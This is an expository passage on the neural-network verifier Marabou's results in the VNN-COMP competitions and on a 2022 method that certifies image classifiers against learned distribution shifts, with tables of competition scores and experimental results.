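Marabou came fifth of 12 tools in 2021, according to *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (Bak, Liu and Johnson, 2021). It scored 339.0 (or 335.3 under another way of measuring start-up time), against 779.7 for α,β-CROWN. On ACAS Xu it came third and solved 183 of 186 queries, with a limit of about two minutes each. Across all benchmarks, 26 of its answers disagreed with those of other tools, the most of any entrant. Judging by the scores, all 26 were on one benchmark of networks with pooling layers, where it ended with -2,260 points. The organisers counted that as zero and cautioned that a mismatched answer might have been correct.

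The 2021 entry divided its processors between a mixed-integer encoding and "a new complete verification procedure" that was then under submission. The timing and the team suggest that this procedure was DeepSoI, but the team did not name it in the description. They mentioned Split-and-Conquer as a feature of Marabou, not as part of the competition set-up.

In 2022 Marabou came seventh of 11 tools with 372.2 points, while α,β-CROWN won with 1,274.9 (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022, *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*). Marabou took part in six benchmarks and each of the top three tools took part in 13, which explains some of the gap. Only one of Marabou's answers was wrong. Its entry used Split-and-Conquer and a "specialized convex optimization procedure" that was probably DeepSoI. PeregriNN finished sixth, although DeepSoI had beaten it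 on the digit networks.

Wu's CV lists second place overall in 2023, presumably for Marabou, but gives no score or configuration. None of these rankings measures the effect of either algorithm alone, because each entry combined several techniques and its rank also depended on the hardware, the networks it could read and the other entrants.

Wu co-organised the competition in 2024 and co-wrote that year's report with Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*. Wu also co-wrote the 2025 and 2026 reports, and VNN-COMP's website lists Wu as a report chair for 2026. Wu did not co-write the official reports for 2021 to 2023, the years of the results above.

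### The leading tools in 2025 and 2026

Marabou was not among the seven ranked tools in 2025. α,β-CROWN came first and NeuralSAT second. The July 2026 competition ranked 13 tools, again without Marabou. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give these scores for the leading four in the main track:

| Place | Tool | Score | Queries solved (of 3,373) |
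|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 |

α,β-CROWN carries linear upper and lower bounds through the network, adjusts them to make them tighter, and splits the query where they are still too loose. A GPU can do these calculations for many sub-queries at once. DeepSoI instead solves a sequence of linear programs, each starting from the previous solution, which is harder to spread over a GPU. NeuralSAT adds a technique from Boolean satisfiability called conflict-driven clause learning: when a combination of phases leads to a contradiction, it records a rule that stops the search from repeating the mistake. Wu and colleagues had named both directions as future work for Marabou, conflict analysis in 2020 and GPU-friendly procedures in 2022.

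Vibecheck was new in 2026 and came within 3% of the winner's score. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. The top eight tools that year all used machines with a GPU, whereas in 2025 PyRAT came third on a machine without one.

Both search algorithms remain part of Marabou. The Marabou team still has a benchmark in VNN-COMP, with 72 queries about image changes that a generative model has learned.

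## Certified robustness under distribution shift

Robustness queries about images usually limit how far each pixel may change. This limit suits faint adversarial noise but poorly describes fog, blur or a slanted digit. Slanting a digit moves white strokes onto black background, so some pixels change from 0 to 1. A per-pixel limit wide enough to allow that would allow every possible image, and no useful classifier could give every image the same label.

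Such changes are examples of distribution shift, in which the images a classifier receives in use differ systematically from its training images. In *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) train a second neural network on examples to learn how a shift alters an image. They then verify the classifier on everything the second network can produce within a stated range. The paper appeared in February 2023 at SaTML, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning.

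### Learning a perturbation set

The perturbation set of an image contains the altered versions on which the classifier must keep its answer. Eric Wong and Zico Kolter proposed in 2020 to learn such sets with a conditional variational autoencoder, and Wu and colleagues adopt their design. The autoencoder trains on pairs, each made up of an original image and a shifted version of it. It has three parts:

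- The encoder takes both images and condenses the change between them into a latent code, which here is a list of eight numbers.
- The generator takes the original image and the code, and learns to reproduce the shifted image.
- The prior network takes only the original image x and predicts which codes are likely for it, as a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for each of the eight numbers.

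After training, verification no longer needs the encoder. The perturbation set of x is

S(x) = { G(x, μ(x) + zσ(x)) : ‖z‖ ≤ δ },

where G is the generator and z is a latent code whose norm, or size, is at most δ. Setting z to zero gives a typical shifted version of the image, not the original. A larger δ admits less typical versions. Because σ(x) sets the scale, δ counts standard deviations, and the same δ can mean a large visible change for one shift and a small one for another.

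The property to verify is that the classifier correctly labels every image in S(x). The generator's output is the classifier's input, so the two networks can be joined into one. The original image is fixed, so only the eight numbers in z vary. The verification query is whether any z within the limit leads to a wrong label.

### Refining the sigmoid

The joined network contains sigmoids, which ReLU verifiers cannot handle exactly. Image generators commonly end in a layer of these functions, 1/(1 + e^(-x)), which turn any number into a pixel value between 0 and 1. The generators here have 784 of them for MNIST and 3,072 for CIFAR-10. Verifiers can eventually represent a ReLU exactly by splitting it into linear cases, but no finite number of splits makes a sigmoid linear because it is curved.

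Earlier work on verification with generative models assumed generators made of linear pieces. Some verifiers did accept sigmoids, but they enclosed each one between straight lines once and had no way to continue if those lines were too loose. Wu and colleagues instead tighten the enclosure step by step, using counter-example-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), an established technique from hardware and software verification:

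1. Enclose each sigmoid between a lower and an upper line that hold over its input range. Leave the ReLUs exact.
2. Run Marabou on this approximation. If the answer is UNSAT, the property holds.
3. If Marabou finds a solution, compare each sigmoid's output in it with the true value. If they all agree, the counter-example is real and the property fails.
4. Otherwise, pick sigmoids with false outputs and give each a new bound, made of two line segments, that excludes the false output. Return to step 2.

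The first refinement adds at most 30 new bounds, and the limit doubles in each later round.

Suppose a sigmoid's input lies between -2 and 2. DeepPoly, a standard method for the first enclosure, draws the upper line through the right-hand end of the curve with a slope of about 0.105. At an input of 0, this line allows outputs up to 0.671, although the true value is 0.5. Marabou might therefore return a solution with input 0 and output 0.6. The refinement adds an upper bound made of two line segments that meet at the true point (0, 0.5). The left segment joins this point to the end of the curve at -2, with a slope of 0.190, and the right segment follows the sigmoid's tangent at 0, with a slope of 0.25.

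| Input | True sigmoid | First upper bound | New upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| -2 | 0.119 | 0.461 | 0.119 |
| -1 | 0.269 | 0.566 | 0.310 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.671 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.776 | 0.750 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 1.000 |

The new bound never falls below the sigmoid curve, because the curve bends upwards left of zero, where a straight line between two of its points lies above it, and downwards right of zero, where a tangent lies above it. The method also keeps the old line, which is tighter than the new bound for inputs above about 1.18. If a false output lies below the curve, the method builds a lower bound in the same way.

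Because the new bound has a corner at zero, the region under it is not convex, and Marabou may have to split on whether the input lies left or right of the corner, much as it splits on a ReLU. The method therefore adds such bounds only where a counter-example shows they are needed. At some points on the curve a single tangent line is enough, so no split is necessary.

Wu and colleagues prove that a suitable two-piece bound exists for any false point and any S-shaped function, including tanh. They also prove that every refined approximation still includes all of the network's true behaviour, so an UNSAT answer is reliable, and that each refinement excludes the counter-example that prompted it. The loop could still run forever, because a curve has infinitely many false points near it and the refinements remove only a few at a time. With sigmoids, the procedure is therefore sound but lacks the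 completeness that Marabou has on ReLU networks.

### How much refinement adds

The main experiment measured the largest δ that each of three methods could certify. The first used the DeepPoly bounds alone, the second added Marabou's search over the ReLUs, and the third also added CEGAR. For each of the first 100 test images that the classifier labelled correctly, the team raised δ in steps of 0.02 until the method failed, with a limit of 20 minutes per attempt. They used shear (slanting) on MNIST and fog on CIFAR-10, with ten generator-classifier pairs in all. The table gives the averages for the smallest and largest pair on each dataset.

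| Shift and networks | Bounds alone | With search | With CEGAR | Time with search | Time with CEGAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shear, smallest | 0.104 | 0.139 | 0.157 | 7.8 s | 84.1 s |
| Shear, largest | 0.082 | 0.116 | 0.122 | 75.7 s | 163.3 s |
| Fog, smallest | 0.219 | 0.273 | 0.287 | 33.5 s | 140.8 s |
| Fog, largest | 0.120 | 0.154 | 0.172 | 7.9 s | 140.2 s |

CEGAR certified a larger average δ than search alone on all ten pairs, but the gains were only about 5% to 13%, less than one 0.02 step in δ. Search contributed more than refinement on every pair. The running times are averages at the largest δ each method proved, so CEGAR's times include harder queries.

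Refining bounds only where necessary worked better than refining them all. When the team gave every MNIST sigmoid two-piece bounds from the start, the average δ for the smallest pair was 0.137, slightly worse than search with plain lines. Three-piece bounds gave the same result.

The gains were larger on networks with sigmoids in their hidden layers. For these, the team used ordinary per-pixel limits and started from PRIMA, a method that bounds several neurons together and is usually tighter than DeepPoly. On the 9x100 network, which has nine layers of 100 neurons, PRIMA alone verified 57 of 99 images and PRIMA with CEGAR verified 96. The average time per verified image rose from 136 to 324 seconds. On the other three networks, the gain was 7 to 13 images. The comparison did not include PRIMA with Marabou's search but without refinement, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from refinement.

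On 35 sigmoid queries from VNN-COMP 2021, α,β-CROWN solved 29. Running CEGAR on the queries it left open solved one more.

### Comparing shifts and training methods

The team next certified one MNIST classifier and one CIFAR-10 classifier against ten learned shifts, again with 100 images and 20 minutes per query. These are the numbers of images certified:

| Dataset | Shift | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
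|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| MNIST | contrast | 90 | 85 | 74 |
| MNIST | blur | 86 | 79 | 65 |
| MNIST | scale | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| MNIST | rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| MNIST | shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10 | brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10 | contrast | 97 | 95 | 77 |
| CIFAR-10 | fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

On MNIST, shifts that move the strokes of a digit were much harder to certify at δ = 0.5 than shifts that change its shading. The published counts do not separate images with a real counter-example from those that timed out. But for shear at δ = 0.5, the average running time was 136 seconds. If that average covers all 100 runs, at most 11 could have reached the 20-minute limit, so most of the failures were probably real counter-examples.

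A last experiment compared four ways of training an MNIST classifier, using shear and 500 images for certification:

| Training method | Accuracy, original images | Accuracy, generated images | Certified, δ = 0.05 | Certified, δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.9% | 71.6% | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 97.8% | 78.7% | 91.4% | 37.0% |
| Adversarial training on pixel changes | 97.0% | 79.5% | 91.0% | 73.8% |
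| Model-based augmentation | 97.2% | 96.5% | 97.2% | 86.6% |

Networks trained with invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features that stay reliable across different data sources, were almost as accurate on generated images as adversarially trained networks, but at δ = 0.1 their certified rate was only half as high. Wu and colleagues conclude that accuracy on shifted images is not a good substitute for verification. The result supports this, although some of the gap could arise because these networks are harder to verify rather than less robust.

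Model-based augmentation did best, but it had the advantage of training the classifier on the kind of shift used in the test. The method comes from earlier work by co-author Alexander Robey, whose dissertation covers both lines of research (Robey 2024, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*).

### How far "real-world" applies

The paper's title refers to real-world distribution shifts, but the experiments used only simulated ones. Wu and colleagues motivate the method with snow on street signs, for which nobody has a simple formula. They produced all their training pairs, however, by running existing image-corruption code on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with strengths drawn at random from fixed ranges, so the generator learned to imitate that code. The method needs only pairs of images, so it could in principle learn from photographs. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that collecting them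 may be expensive, for instance when it means photographing the same street at different times of day, but argue that safety-critical uses may justify the cost.

A certificate also covers only the images the generator produces. Wong and Kolter proved that, if training goes well enough, some small code will probably make the generator produce an image close to any given real shifted image. The certificate still doesn't cover the real image itself, and Wu and colleagues accept that the theorem's conditions may not hold in practice.

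The values of δ are also small. The largest in the experiments, 0.5, limits each of the eight numbers in a code to within half a standard deviation of its mean. If the numbers follow the normal distribution that the prior network predicts, each falls in that range about 38% of the time, and all eight do so together less than once in 2,000 draws. The range therefore covers a small share of the possible codes, though it could cover a larger share of distinct images if some of the eight numbers hardly affect the picture.

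The classifiers are also far smaller than those in practical use. The largest MNIST classifier has hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons, and the CIFAR-10 classifiers have two convolutional layers with three filters each. Wu and his coauthors attributed this to the limits of the verifiers available inside the CEGAR loop and expected those verifiers to improve.

Wu and his co-authors respond to concerns about the generator's quality mainly by saying that people should inspect its output. If the image produced by a failed verification looks realistic, the classifier is at fault. If it does not, the generator needs more training data in that region. They compare this to industrial practice, in which verification teams keep revising a specification together with product teams. Inspection is a sensible safeguard, but it is better at catching unrealistic images than missing ones, because a generator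 that never produces heavy fog will not yield a counter-example containing it.

Within these limits, Wu and colleagues offer a stronger kind of guarantee than Wong and Kolter had for learned shifts, because theirs is deterministic and covers every code in the set. Wong and Kolter used randomised smoothing, which classifies many randomly altered copies of an input and takes the most common answer. The resulting guarantee is probabilistic, because it relies on a sample, and it applies to the voting procedure instead of the original network. However, smoothing only requires running the network, so it can handle much larger networks.

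### The dist-shift benchmark and later work

The Marabou team's VNN-COMP benchmark, dist-shift, comes from this work and is officially labeled 2023. According to Kaulen and colleagues, it connects a generator that has learned shear to an MNIST classifier, and each query concerns the perturbation set of one image. The 72 queries share a six-hour time limit, an average of five minutes each. Marabou entered the benchmark in 2024, and Brix and colleagues list it third of eight tools overall that year.

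In 2025, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA solved all 72 of these queries, PyRAT solved 71 and NNV solved 54. Ladner and colleagues report that six tools solved all 72 in 2026. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that tries an attack and then computes bounds without any search, solved 61 (85%). Its developer, Konstantin Kaulen, suggests treating a benchmark as largely solved when this simple approach handles almost every query. The dist-shift benchmark is close to that point and no longer separates the leading tools.

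α,β-CROWN now has its own way to make progress on sigmoids, called GenBaB. It extends the tool's case splitting from ReLUs to general non-linear functions. Splitting a sigmoid's input range lets the verifier fit tighter lines to each part, so it too can continue when the first enclosure fails. Unlike CEGAR, it does not need a false counter-example to show it where to refine.

Verification with generative models has also moved to larger networks. A team at Stony Brook University proposed the cGAN benchmark, which joins a generator of road images to a network that estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead. Its networks have up to 68 million parameters, and some include vision transformers. But they have only five inputs, which makes them easier to verify than their size suggests. In 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each solved 20 of the benchmark's 21 queries.

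*Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) applies a related idea to driving. Its framework, SEVIN, learns a latent space from camera images and verifies a vehicle's controller over whole regions of that space. To test robustness, it builds further latent spaces from images with altered brightness or motion blur.
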